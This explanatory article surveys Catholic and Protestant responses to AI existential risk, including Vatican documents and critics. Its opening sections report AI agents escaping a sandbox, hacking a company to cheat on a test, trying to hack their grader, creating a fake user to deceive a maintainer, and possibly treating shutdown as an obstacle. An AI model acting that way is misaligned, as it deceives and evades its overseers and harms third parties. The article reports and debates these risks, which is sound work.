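# How religious traditions reason about technological catastrophe and existential risk from AI

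## The risk in question and the religious ideas applied to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone, or leave people alive but permanently cut off from the future they might have had. Until recently, it was discussed mostly by philosophers and computer scientists. Christian, Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist writers now discuss it too, drawing on much older ideas about who governs the world, how history ends and what happens to people who overreach. They disagree within religions as well as between them. Two members of the same church, for example, may disagree about whether God would permit such a disaster.

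The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk, which is one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. AI is one possible source of such risk, along with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroids. A disaster that kills millions is not existential in this sense if societies recover from it. Riedener (2021) adopts this definition in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, which draws on the thought of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas.

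Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build such systems, defines it similarly, as a system better than all humans at most cognitive tasks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not want. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person asks.

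### How a misaligned system could threaten everyone

The argument starts with how developers train a model. They score its outputs and adjust it until it produces more of the kind that score well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped to invent the method, now regards it as a stopgap, as does the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Hinton's reason, which is that a system that produces answers people like does not necessarily pursue the goals they intended.

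The gap between score and intention does little harm in a weak system. It matters more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, such as running code or sending messages. An agent can raise its score by cheating, and people may stand in the way. Christiano cites a 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the human maintainer became an obstacle, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was fine.

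A capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to resist correction even without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on and controls more computers and money. Canadian Muslim Journal's *Humility or Hubris* (2026) repeats Christiano's version of this argument, that a far more capable system might treat a shutdown switch as another obstacle to get around.

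The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. AI already does part of the research that produces the next generation of AI, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the loop runs fast, systems could become more capable than their supervisors before anyone has learned to correct the systems' goals. Hinton compares the supervisors to a five-year-old in charge of a tough adult, except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater.

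The last step in the chain is what Christiano calls an AI takeover, and *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition. AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change, or soon after it if nobody could keep the environment habitable. Even if everyone lived, he says, humans would no longer determine their own future. That loss of self-determination falls under the second half of Bostrom's definition.

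Some steps in this argument have more support than others. Developers have seen models cheat on tests, but a takeover is a forecast. A critic needs to refute only one step to defeat the argument, for instance by showing that self-improvement slows down or that people can correct wrong goals in time.

### How the question reached the pulpits in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and test data for other developers, detected an intruder in its systems and suspected an AI agent acting alone. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then announced that two of its models were responsible, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model still in internal testing. OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be sealed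 off. The models got onto the internet without human direction. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

Observers disagreed about what to call this. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people had chosen to switch the safeguards off, and that talk of rogue AI shifts some of the blame away from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, considered it the most autonomous hacking yet by a language model. Cools has a strong point about blame, but it does less to weaken the argument for risk, because OpenAI's decision to lower the safeguards does not explain why the models picked a target outside the test.

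In September, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the July incident, in which the agents behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

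That would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, though Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work within each leading company with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training.

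The most widely circulated warnings came in November at the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series in Toronto. Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. On a podcast days later, he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports him saying there that the risk for the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at roughly 10% if development continues unchecked.

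These numbers measure different things. Christiano's are for an AI takeover, which some or most people might survive, while Hinton's is for extinction. They also differ in time span and in assumptions about how fast companies develop AI. All of them are informed people's judgements, since there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

Religious newspapers and preachers took up the subject within weeks, when the public was already uneasy about AI. In mid-September, *AI takeover* in Evangelicals Now gathered the views of British Christian scientists and ministers on the July attack and Amodei's essay. In *Is AI going to kill us?*, published in October by a newspaper for Churches of Christ, Ross (2026) put the title question to a ministry technology strategist. In *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) described the experience of Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor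 in Orangeburg, South Carolina, whose congregation of about 150 had been asking him about AI. Hutchinson said that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had not seen greater anxiety about anything, including war and the economy. In Canada, the Muslim editorial that relayed Christiano's warning about the shutdown switch responded directly to the Hinton Lectures.

### Four recurring ideas

Providence is God's continuing care for and government of the world. The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), an opinion piece on an American Christian news site, applies this idea to AI by asserting that the final word belongs to Jesus Christ. Some believers go further and hold that God will prevent the worst outcomes for humanity, a belief that may be called providential confidence. Belief in providence does not require this confidence, since a person can hold that God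 governs everything and also that he lets people suffer the results of what they build.

Eschatology is teaching about the last things, such as the end of the world, judgement and what follows. For Christians its centre is the Parousia, the return of Christ at the end of history. Hutchinson opened a recent sermon with the Book of Revelation, the prophetic last book of the New Testament, and argued that AI has a place in the end times. Other Christians distrust this kind of reading. In The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), the New Testament scholar N.T. Wright calls speculation about the Antichrist, the great enemy of Christ in the last days, a "very American" concern. Theogenic endings, which God brings about, also differ from anthropogenic endings, which human beings bring about. A scriptural promise of a theogenic ending does not obviously rule out an anthropogenic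 one.

Stewardship is the duty to care for a world that belongs to God or that people hold in trust for others. Wright appeals to it when he urges Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibility to machines. The Arabic term for such a steward is *khalīfah*, and Canadian Muslim Journal applies it to people who use AI in medicine or to help newcomers overcome a language barrier.

Hubris means claiming powers or a status beyond what is proper to human beings, which Christian ethics treats as the sin of pride. Aquinas, following Augustine, described the proud man as one who "aims higher than he is". Riedener applies this idea to technology. If a machine that humanity could not control wiped it out, humanity would have overrated its own mastery and made a decision over life and death that Aquinas reserves to God.

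Writers turn most readily to the story of the Tower of Babel in Genesis 11. The people of the earth, who share one language, begin building a city and a tower with its top in the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God comes down, confuses their language so that they cannot understand one another, and scatters them, and they stop building the city.

David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, told Evangelicals Now that people have used technology to seek fame, fortune and security outside God since Babel. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister who works on AI ethics, finds the same overreach in the story, but also hope, because God's plans for humanity continue after it. Babel is a warning because the builders go too far, but a hopeful reader may also take God's intervention before they finish as a precedent for rescue.

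### Who speaks for a tradition

Religious statements about AI differ in authority. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope to the whole Catholic communion. Catholics owe it serious assent, though it does not by itself create a dogma. A council of Muslim jurists may issue a fatwa, a reasoned opinion on a point of religious law, and a board of rabbis may issue written rulings. These opinions and rulings apply to those who accept the body's authority, and other Muslims or Jews may follow another body or a single trusted scholar. No single office sets teaching for all Protestants or all Buddhists.

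Most Protestant, Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist writing on AI risk is the work of individuals. Hutchinson answers to a congregation, and Wright's influence rests on his scholarship. Riedener concedes that there is no single Christian moral doctrine, and he chooses Aquinas because his thought is elaborate and influential. An editorial in one Muslim journal is good evidence of how some Muslims reason, but not of what Islam teaches. A pope can issue teachings on the worth of human life that bind Catholics, but his office gives him no special knowledge of how fast software will improve.

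### How likely, how bad, and what to do

Much confusion in this debate comes from failing to separate how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how people should respond to it. Its likelihood depends mainly on technology and politics. Older estimates of the chance of extinction from all causes already varied widely. Riedener cites an informal poll of risk experts who gave 19% for this century, and a British government review of climate economics that assumed 9.5% over a hundred years. Theology bears on likelihood at one point, when a believer says that God will not let extinction happen, but that belief does not make extinction any less bad.

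A common secular argument that human extinction would be very bad rests on the number of future lives it would prevent. Suppose humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time, each living for a hundred years. That makes 100 million billion future people. Raising the chance of such a future by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth, on average, about a billion lives. Riedener reaches a similar verdict on religious grounds. A species that wiped itself out would fail, as a whole and with no second attempt, in the purpose God gave it, however many people would otherwise have been born.

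What people should do depends on both answers, and also on which measures work and who can take them. People who share a fear can want different measures. Amodei wants to slow the leading companies. Constantin reports that Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. In Britain, 70 members of both houses of Parliament want an international ban on developing superintelligence. People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about how likely extinction is. John Wyatt, a research scientist in a Christian partnership on AI, told Evangelicals Now that talk of human extinction "seems overblown", yet he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. The newspaper's other interviewees were also divided over extinction, but they agreed with him that Christians should not simply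 reject AI.

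## Catholic teaching from Antiqua et Nova to Magnifica Humanitas

Most of the Vatican's official teaching on AI is in two documents. *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) is a note issued by two Vatican departments with Pope Francis's approval. *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") is an encyclical that his successor, Leo XIV, published in May 2026. An encyclical carries more authority than a note, but the note discusses existential risk more openly, and critics of the encyclical have asked why.

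### Stewardship, weapons and idols in Antiqua et Nova

*Antiqua et Nova* begins from stewardship. In Genesis 2:15 God puts the first human being in a garden to till and keep it, and the Vatican takes this as a description of the purpose of human intelligence (paragraphs 1 and 24–25). On this reading, God gave the world its own order and called people to cultivate and care for it. Science and technology help them do so, and making machines can therefore be a way of cooperating with God. But stewards hold the world in trust and may not do whatever they like with it. In paragraph 38 the Vatican says that not every technical advance is real progress, and it opposes applications that threaten the sanctity of life or the dignity of the person.

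*Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, with a body, a soul, relationships and a conscience. Engineers use the word more narrowly, and call a system intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them (10–11). Paragraph 9 introduces artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could do any task within the scope of human intelligence. The Vatican reports that some people expect AGI to grow into superintelligence, while others fear that it could "eclipse the human person". A footnote to paragraph 10 adds that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would be intelligent only in the engineers' functional sense. This judgement about the machine's nature sets no limit on what the machine could do.

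Paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et Nova* comes close to the problem of misalignment. It states that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", even when they take paths that nobody can reconstruct. It then concedes that as systems learn more independently, people may lose some of their ability to keep them serving human purposes. These statements are hard to reconcile. The argument that AI could take over starts from the possibility that training gives a system goals that nobody assigned. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had assigned its models a test, but nobody had told them to target the company. The Vatican had at least warned of a loss of control eighteen months earlier.

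Antiqua et Nova uses the term "existential risk" in paragraph 101, in a passage on war. The passage starts with lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. These weapons make war easier to wage and could set off an arms race beyond human oversight (99). Francis had urged a ban on their use because no machine should ever choose to take a human life (100). The Vatican warns that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, some AI researchers speak of an "existential risk" to the survival of entire regions or of humanity itself. The Vatican says this danger "demands serious attention".

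This use of the term is looser than Bostrom's, since he would not count the loss of a region as existential if humanity recovered. Paragraph 101 is also about weapons, whereas Christiano and Hinton fear systems that escape control whether or not anybody has armed them. The Vatican discusses AGI in paragraphs 9 and 104 and extinction in paragraph 101, but it does not connect the two in any of these paragraphs.

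In paragraph 102 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican acknowledges that theoretical risks deserve attention but considers the possible misuse of AI by malicious people more pressing, given what people have already done to each other with less powerful tools. That ranking was reasonable in January 2025. The July 2026 attack has weakened it because no malicious person directed those models, but a single incident in which nobody was hurt does not overturn it.

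Paragraph 103 bears on whether God would let humanity destroy itself. The Vatican quotes John Paul II, who said that people can now turn the world into a garden or a pile of rubble, and Francis, who said that they are free to use their intelligence for "mutual destruction". It asks for a clear stand against technologies that inherently threaten human life, so that humanity does not destroy itself. The Vatican assumes that human freedom extends that far but does not argue for it here, and it does not answer a believer who trusts God to step in first. Its appeal would be much less urgent, though, if such a rescue were certain.

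The note also warns that hoping for too much from AGI can become idolatry, the worship of a made thing in place of God (104–106). The Psalms mock idols that have mouths and cannot speak, and the note observes that AI may be more seductive because it can speak, or seems to. People who treat AI as greater than themselves would be worshipping humanity itself, which in this way becomes "enslaved to its own work" (105). This slavery is spiritual and does not depend on the machine having any power of its own, so the warning would stand even if fears of a takeover proved unfounded. It also has a practical side, since paragraph 104 opens with the remark that humanity is ceding control of the world's resources to machines, and people who revere a system are less likely to refuse it more control.

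### Leo XIV's encyclical

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and presented it at the Vatican ten days later. He chose the signing date to mark the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter responding to industrial capitalism, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Rerum Novarum* began the Church's social doctrine, its teaching on work, property, politics and the economy. Leo XIV, who took his papal name in honour of Leo XIII, applies the principles of that doctrine to AI. They include the common good, solidarity with the vulnerable, the belief that God intends the goods of the earth for everyone, and subsidiarity, which means that larger bodies should not take over decisions that smaller ones can make well.

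Leo sets out his view by contrasting two building projects in the Bible, the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls in the Book of Nehemiah (7–10). Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, returns to the ruined city and organises its families and trades to each repair a stretch of wall. For Leo, Babel represents technology that a few people direct for power and efficiency at the expense of human dignity, while Jerusalem represents work that many people share, in discussion with one another and for the good of all.

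Wilkinson and other Christian readers of Babel concentrate on people who seek security without God. Leo adds a political fault, that a few people decide and everyone else lives with the result. He also says that believers need not simply refuse AI but may build with it if they build as Nehemiah did, and he urges them not to be afraid to get their hands dirty on the "construction site" of their time.

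Before describing the technology, Leo cautions that any statement about AI may soon be out of date and that the people who design the systems understand them only in part (98). He writes that developers have "cultivated" present systems more than they have "built" them, because they create a framework within which the intelligence grows and do not design every detail. The systems' inner workings remain largely unknown. Researchers who fear misalignment begin from the same fact, since nobody can be sure that a system has the intended goals if nobody can identify its goals from its inner workings. Leo concludes that the world needs more scientific research and more moral and spiritual discernment.

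In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV denies that AI understands anything. He writes that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence, and often surpass it in speed and computational capacity, but their power "remains entirely tied to data processing". They have no body, experiences or moral conscience, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from within what love, work or responsibility is. When they learn, they adapt statistically to data and feedback, whereas a person grows through mistakes, forgiveness and loyalty. Because Leo writes in the present tense, he leaves the question of future machines slightly more open than the Vatican did in the footnote in *Antiqua et Nova*, which ruled on hypothetical AGI.

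Leo argues in paragraph 106 that AI can develop faster than the laws and institutions that should govern it, so he defends prudence, rigorous evaluation and, at times, "a slower pace in adopting AI". Slowing adoption is a more modest proposal than Amodei's, which was to slow the improvement of the models themselves. In paragraph 107 Leo goes further and asks for political involvement capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities still have time to take part and ask questions.

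In paragraph 107 he also criticises "alignment", the usual name for efforts to make AI pursue human values. He argues that whoever controls AI will impose a private moral vision, which will then become the "invisible infrastructure" of everyone's systems, though he does not object to the aim of alignment. He wants developers' ethical frameworks to be discussed openly and judged by shared standards of social justice.

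Leo's worry about alignment is whose values an AI system receives, while Christiano's is whether anyone can reliably give it any. Leo's criticism assumes that developers will succeed, whereas the argument for an AI takeover assumes that they may fail. If they fail, public debate about the right values will not help much, because the system will not have those values either. If they succeed, Leo's worry becomes the more serious one, since a small group would then control a very powerful and obedient system. A government that wanted to guard against both dangers would need outsiders with access to the leading companies, which Leo's demand for public scrutiny also supports.

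Leo's most quoted demand is that AI be "disarmed" (110). OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that, when presenting the encyclical, he traced the demand to conversations with industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. In the encyclical, disarming AI means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition that Leo finds in business and the contest over knowledge as well as in the military. In paragraph 200, on war, he calls it imperative to establish a shared framework, including an international one, to "curb the technological arms race" and protect civilians and the infrastructure they depend on. He does not specify what the framework should contain or who should enforce it.

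Leo's longest discussion of the future concerns transhumanism and posthumanism (115–128). Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and posthumanists expect it to change people so much that they may no longer be human in the present sense. Leo recognises that these are loose families of ideas, but he writes that they share a belief in the central role of technology and a wish to transcend the human condition. He defends limits against them because people grow through weakness and dependence as well as strength. He had already written in paragraph 12 that building for the common good means accepting human weakness without treating it as an error to correct.

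This passage is relevant to existential risk, although Leo does not use the term there. Bostrom's definition includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and people who apply it must decide what that potential is. A transhumanist might count it as a great loss if human beings never outgrew their present bodies and minds. On Leo's principles, it could be a loss if they did so by discarding their limits, even if everyone survived and was content.

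### The missing word

Neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" appears in the encyclical. Within days of publication, several readers who worry about AI risk called this its main failing. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, agreed with Leo about the race for more powerful algorithms, autonomous weapons and private companies that make decisions for everyone. But it compared much of the text to an AI ethics paper from 2022, with its attention to biased algorithms, water use and data ownership. It argued that the retraining Leo offered to workers who lose their jobs might help with modest unemployment, but not with job losses on the scale that AI companies hope for. It also criticized him for not acknowledging the catastrophic risks that leading scientists see in AGI, although the Vatican had discussed both AGI and catastrophe in *Antiqua et Nova* sixteen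 months before.

Transformer also contrasted Leo with Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI and who had written in Transformer that "the development of superintelligence cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight." Benanti treats superintelligence as a real prospect that calls for policy now. His call for oversight is milder than the international ban some British parliamentarians want, though much depends on what he would regard as sufficient. As an adviser he does not speak for the pope, but his sentence shows that a Catholic close to the Vatican could name the danger without contradicting the Church's teaching on the human person.

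In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström welcomes the encyclical as a possible contribution to a broad alliance against reckless AI companies, and praises paragraphs 98 and 107. He says its "worse flaw" is that Leo never discusses the risk from a misaligned superintelligence, which implies that the risk is too remote to take seriously. He traces this omission to paragraph 99, suggesting that someone who believes AI only imitates intelligence may easily conclude that it can never challenge humanity's place at the top. He sees some tension between this view and paragraph 98, where Leo admits that these systems change fast and that people know little about them.

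Häggström gives Leo more credit than he gives secular writers who dismiss AI as mere statistics. He says their argument would also rule out human understanding, since a brain consists of simple parts that understand nothing. A pope can answer that a person has an immortal soul as well as a brain, which Häggström considers mistaken but coherent.

His explanation of Leo's silence on existential risk is less convincing than his complaint about it. Leo does not deny that AI is capable. He writes in paragraph 99 that it often surpasses people in speed and computational capacity, and whether a machine that understands nothing can still be dangerous is a separate question. *Antiqua et Nova* takes at least as firm a line on what machines lack, yet it states that existential risk demands serious attention, so a Catholic view of the soul did not force Leo to leave the subject out.

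A non-Catholic Christian reviewer from the effective altruism movement, whose members often work on AI risk, made a milder version of the same objection. The reviewer accepted paragraph 99 as a spiritual claim about what human beings are, but feared that many readers would take it to mean that AI can never match human abilities. The reviewer also thought the Tower of Babel was a missed opportunity, because a few companies racing to build superintelligence on everyone's behalf, without asking them, would have been an obvious modern example. Leo also doesn't mention biological weapons that people might make with the help of AI, a danger that requires no speculation about machines with goals of their own.

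Social doctrine's focus on injustice that people suffer now explains the emphasis of *Magnifica Humanitas* better than it justifies the omission. Leo XIII wrote in 1891 about the factories of his own time, and Leo XIV starts with the low-paid workers who label training data and with people who may lose their jobs. But the Church has often taught about disasters that had not happened. The bishops of the Second Vatican Council called for an entirely new attitude to war because of weapons that could destroy whole populations, and *Antiqua et Nova* quotes their words beside its passage on existential risk. In *Magnifica Humanitas* itself, Leo XIV looks ahead to mass unemployment and to the ambitions of the transhumanists. Leading companies are also trying to build superintelligence today, and the power that a few people exercise over everyone else by trying is a present matter of justice, whether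 or not they succeed.

Leo may also have wanted the letter to last. Catholics still read *Rerum Novarum* after 135 years, and Leo warns in paragraph 98 that statements about AI date quickly. If he had predicted an AI takeover and progress then slowed, he would have lost some authority. This is a good reason not to give dates or probabilities, but a weaker reason not to mention takeover at all, because a conditional principle does not go out of date. "Nobody may build a machine that nobody can control" would still be true in a century, whatever engineers achieve, while discussion of retraining schemes and data centres' water consumption is likely to date sooner.

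The best defence of Leo is that his remedies would reduce the danger even though he does not name it. Slower adoption, independent scrutiny and an end to the race are close to what many AI safety researchers want. But the danger may arise before a system is released, and his remedies do not fully cover that stage. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July was still in internal testing, and a rule about how fast society adopts AI does nothing about unreleased systems. Leo could not have known of that attack in May, but he did know that companies wanted to build systems more capable than any person.

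Häggström also argued that Leo or his staff very probably used AI to write large parts of the encyclical, citing reports by two other writers, one of whom thought Anthropic's Claude the most likely assistant. AI-detection software also flags passages, especially in the Italian text. Popes have long relied on drafters, and a text becomes papal teaching because a pope signs it, so the use of AI would not affect the letter's authority. But Häggström worries that AI systems may have values that conflict with human ones, and he is uneasy about letting them influence documents that will shape how humanity deals with AI.

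*Magnifica Humanitas* does not say whether an AI takeover is a real threat, so Catholics cannot cite the encyclical as teaching either that it is or that it isn't. To judge the question, they have the same evidence as everyone else, along with the brief statement in *Antiqua et Nova* that the danger deserves serious attention.

### After the encyclical

Since May, the Vatican has acted on AI beyond issuing the encyclical. The day after signing it, Leo XIV set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions (*Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, 2026). In July, the Vatican hosted more than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates for a summit on AI security risks, which Adibuah's *Vatican hosts Nobel laureates, experts to discuss AI security risks* (2026) describes as inspired by the encyclical. In August, Leo called human dignity and AI "one of the defining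 questions of our age" (*To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, 2026). In September, he asked for a "responsible and discerning approach" to AI and climate change (Catholic Culture, *Pope Leo calls for 'responsible and discerning approach' to AI, climate change*).

That same month Amodei and other industry leaders called for a slowdown, and close to 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. In *Experts: Calls for AI slowdown worth heeding*, Gina Christian (2026) asked two Catholics who work on AI about these calls. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes a question-answering system trained on Church teaching, called them "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's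 Markkula Center and belongs to a Vatican working group on AI ethics, argued that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should greatly respect their judgement.

Green's argument has some force, since engineers at these companies see models before anyone else does. Insiders also have their own interests, and an executive might welcome rules that burden smaller competitors. That motive is a less likely explanation for the hundreds of employees who asked to slow down the work that pays them. Green and Sanders spoke as individuals, so their opinions are not Church teaching, and neither derived his answer from doctrine. Both relied on insiders' reports, which are an appropriate sort of evidence for a question about likelihood.

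On 30 October, the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, organised a dialogue with the Future of Life Institute, the closest contact so far between the papacy and people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Members of the Vatican's AI commission took part. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* includes a statement by one participant, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell said that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success could well kill everyone. He urged a shift to systems that are guaranteed to stay under control. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, told the Vatican that its moral leadership could help bring about this shift.

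Leo then addressed the group. His text appears in Italian as Leo XIV (2026), *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, and in English in Marcus (2026), *Report from the Vatican*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended. Leo made five points. The future of AI is not fixed in advance, so people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, when necessary, reject them. Machines are tools, not persons. People must keep effective oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. AI must serve the common good, not a privileged few. Finally, the world needs institutions, above all international ones, that can put well-known ethical principles into practice.

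None of the five points mentions extinction or superintelligence, but in the first Leo came nearer to the subject than he had in May. He told the scientists that a reliable system which serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". This is close to the conditional principle that the encyclical lacked, though Leo only compared the value of the two systems and did not forbid building the second.

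Leo's second point was that giving AI systems legal rights or personhood, as some people propose, would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity". Cools had made a similar complaint about the phrase "rogue AI" after the Hugging Face attack. Because the objection concerns who should answer for the harm, it holds even if a system acts in ways that none of its makers intended. His third point repeated that AI must be "disarmed". Leo had in mind border control databases as well as target lists, since both can reduce a person to a data point, and he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

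Leo called the need for institutions perhaps the most urgent of all, and the Associated Press report *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) led with it. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that others can examine and challenge companies' decisions about how they develop AI and people harmed by it have a remedy. This time he spoke of development as well as use, which closes part of the gap left by the encyclical's call for slower adoption. Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside the leading companies is one form that independent oversight could take. Marcus endorsed all five points and said he agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is untenable. A listener could support the five points without sharing Russell's estimate of the odds, because Leo based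 none of them on a forecast.

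## Protestant and evangelical responses to warnings of AI takeover

Nobody could give an address like Pope Leo's on behalf of all Protestants, because they belong to thousands of separate churches, most of which give the Bible more authority than any church leader. The Archbishop of Canterbury, Sarah Mullally, raised concerns about AI in June 2026 (Christian Today, *Archbishop of Canterbury highlights benefits and risks of AI*). She is the most senior bishop in the Church of England, but even its members are free to disagree with her. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and the duty to spread the faith. They are even harder to speak for because they form a movement within many churches rather than a church of their own.

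Protestants have therefore answered the warnings mostly in columns, interviews, sermons and lectures. They disagree about whether to believe the people giving the warnings and about what the Bible leads them to expect before the end of the world.

### What Southern Baptists have said

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, was among the first churches to make formal statements on AI. Each June its congregations send delegates, called messengers, to a meeting that votes on resolutions. The resolutions are not binding, because Southern Baptist pastors and churches govern themselves (Christianity Today, 2025).

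In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm, published an evangelical statement of principles on AI. The ERLC counts more than 70 leaders among the signatories. According to Public Square Magazine's *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, they started from the belief that technology cannot have moral agency or responsibility. In the last of the statement's twelve articles, the signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but they did not fear the future, because nothing people create could thwart God's plan of redemption or replace human beings as the bearers of his image. The article expresses trust in providence but leaves open whether God's plan guarantees humanity's survival.

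Messengers to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted their first resolution on AI in New Orleans in June 2023. Two weeks earlier, hundreds of AI experts and executives, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023), the messengers chose to approach AI "from a place of eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace", meaning with confidence in what God will do at the end of history. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* reports that they also called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using it. Neither the 2019 statement nor the 2023 resolution mentions human extinction.

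Since then the convention has concentrated on AI in church life. In September 2025 the ERLC published a 39-page guide advising church leaders not to take shortcuts with AI when preparing sermons. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists eleven resolutions from the June 2026 meeting. None is about AI, and the closest is about the importance of meeting in person in a digital age. The messengers voted a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the lack of a resolution does not show what Southern Baptists think of the warnings that followed it.

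### Whether to believe the companies

Russell Moore, who ran the ERLC when it published the 2019 statement, now writes for Christianity Today, the best-known American evangelical magazine. In his September 2026 column *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) points out that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and he asks why no one cares. He grants in the title that many readers dislike these men, but unpleasant people can still be right. Admitting that they may not be able to control what they sell also goes against the executives' interests, because it invites regulation.

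Gavin Merrifield, who leads the British organisation Christians in Science, is more suspicious of them. He told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about companies that start to call for caution just as their investments and proposed share prices look shaky. Executives may gain from such warnings, because a product that could take over the world sounds powerful. But Merrifield also observed that people outside the companies have been calling for caution for many years. If so, the case for caution does not depend on the companies' honesty. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Merrifield accepts that AI "potentially endangers much", so he doubts the companies' reasons for speaking now more than the warning itself.

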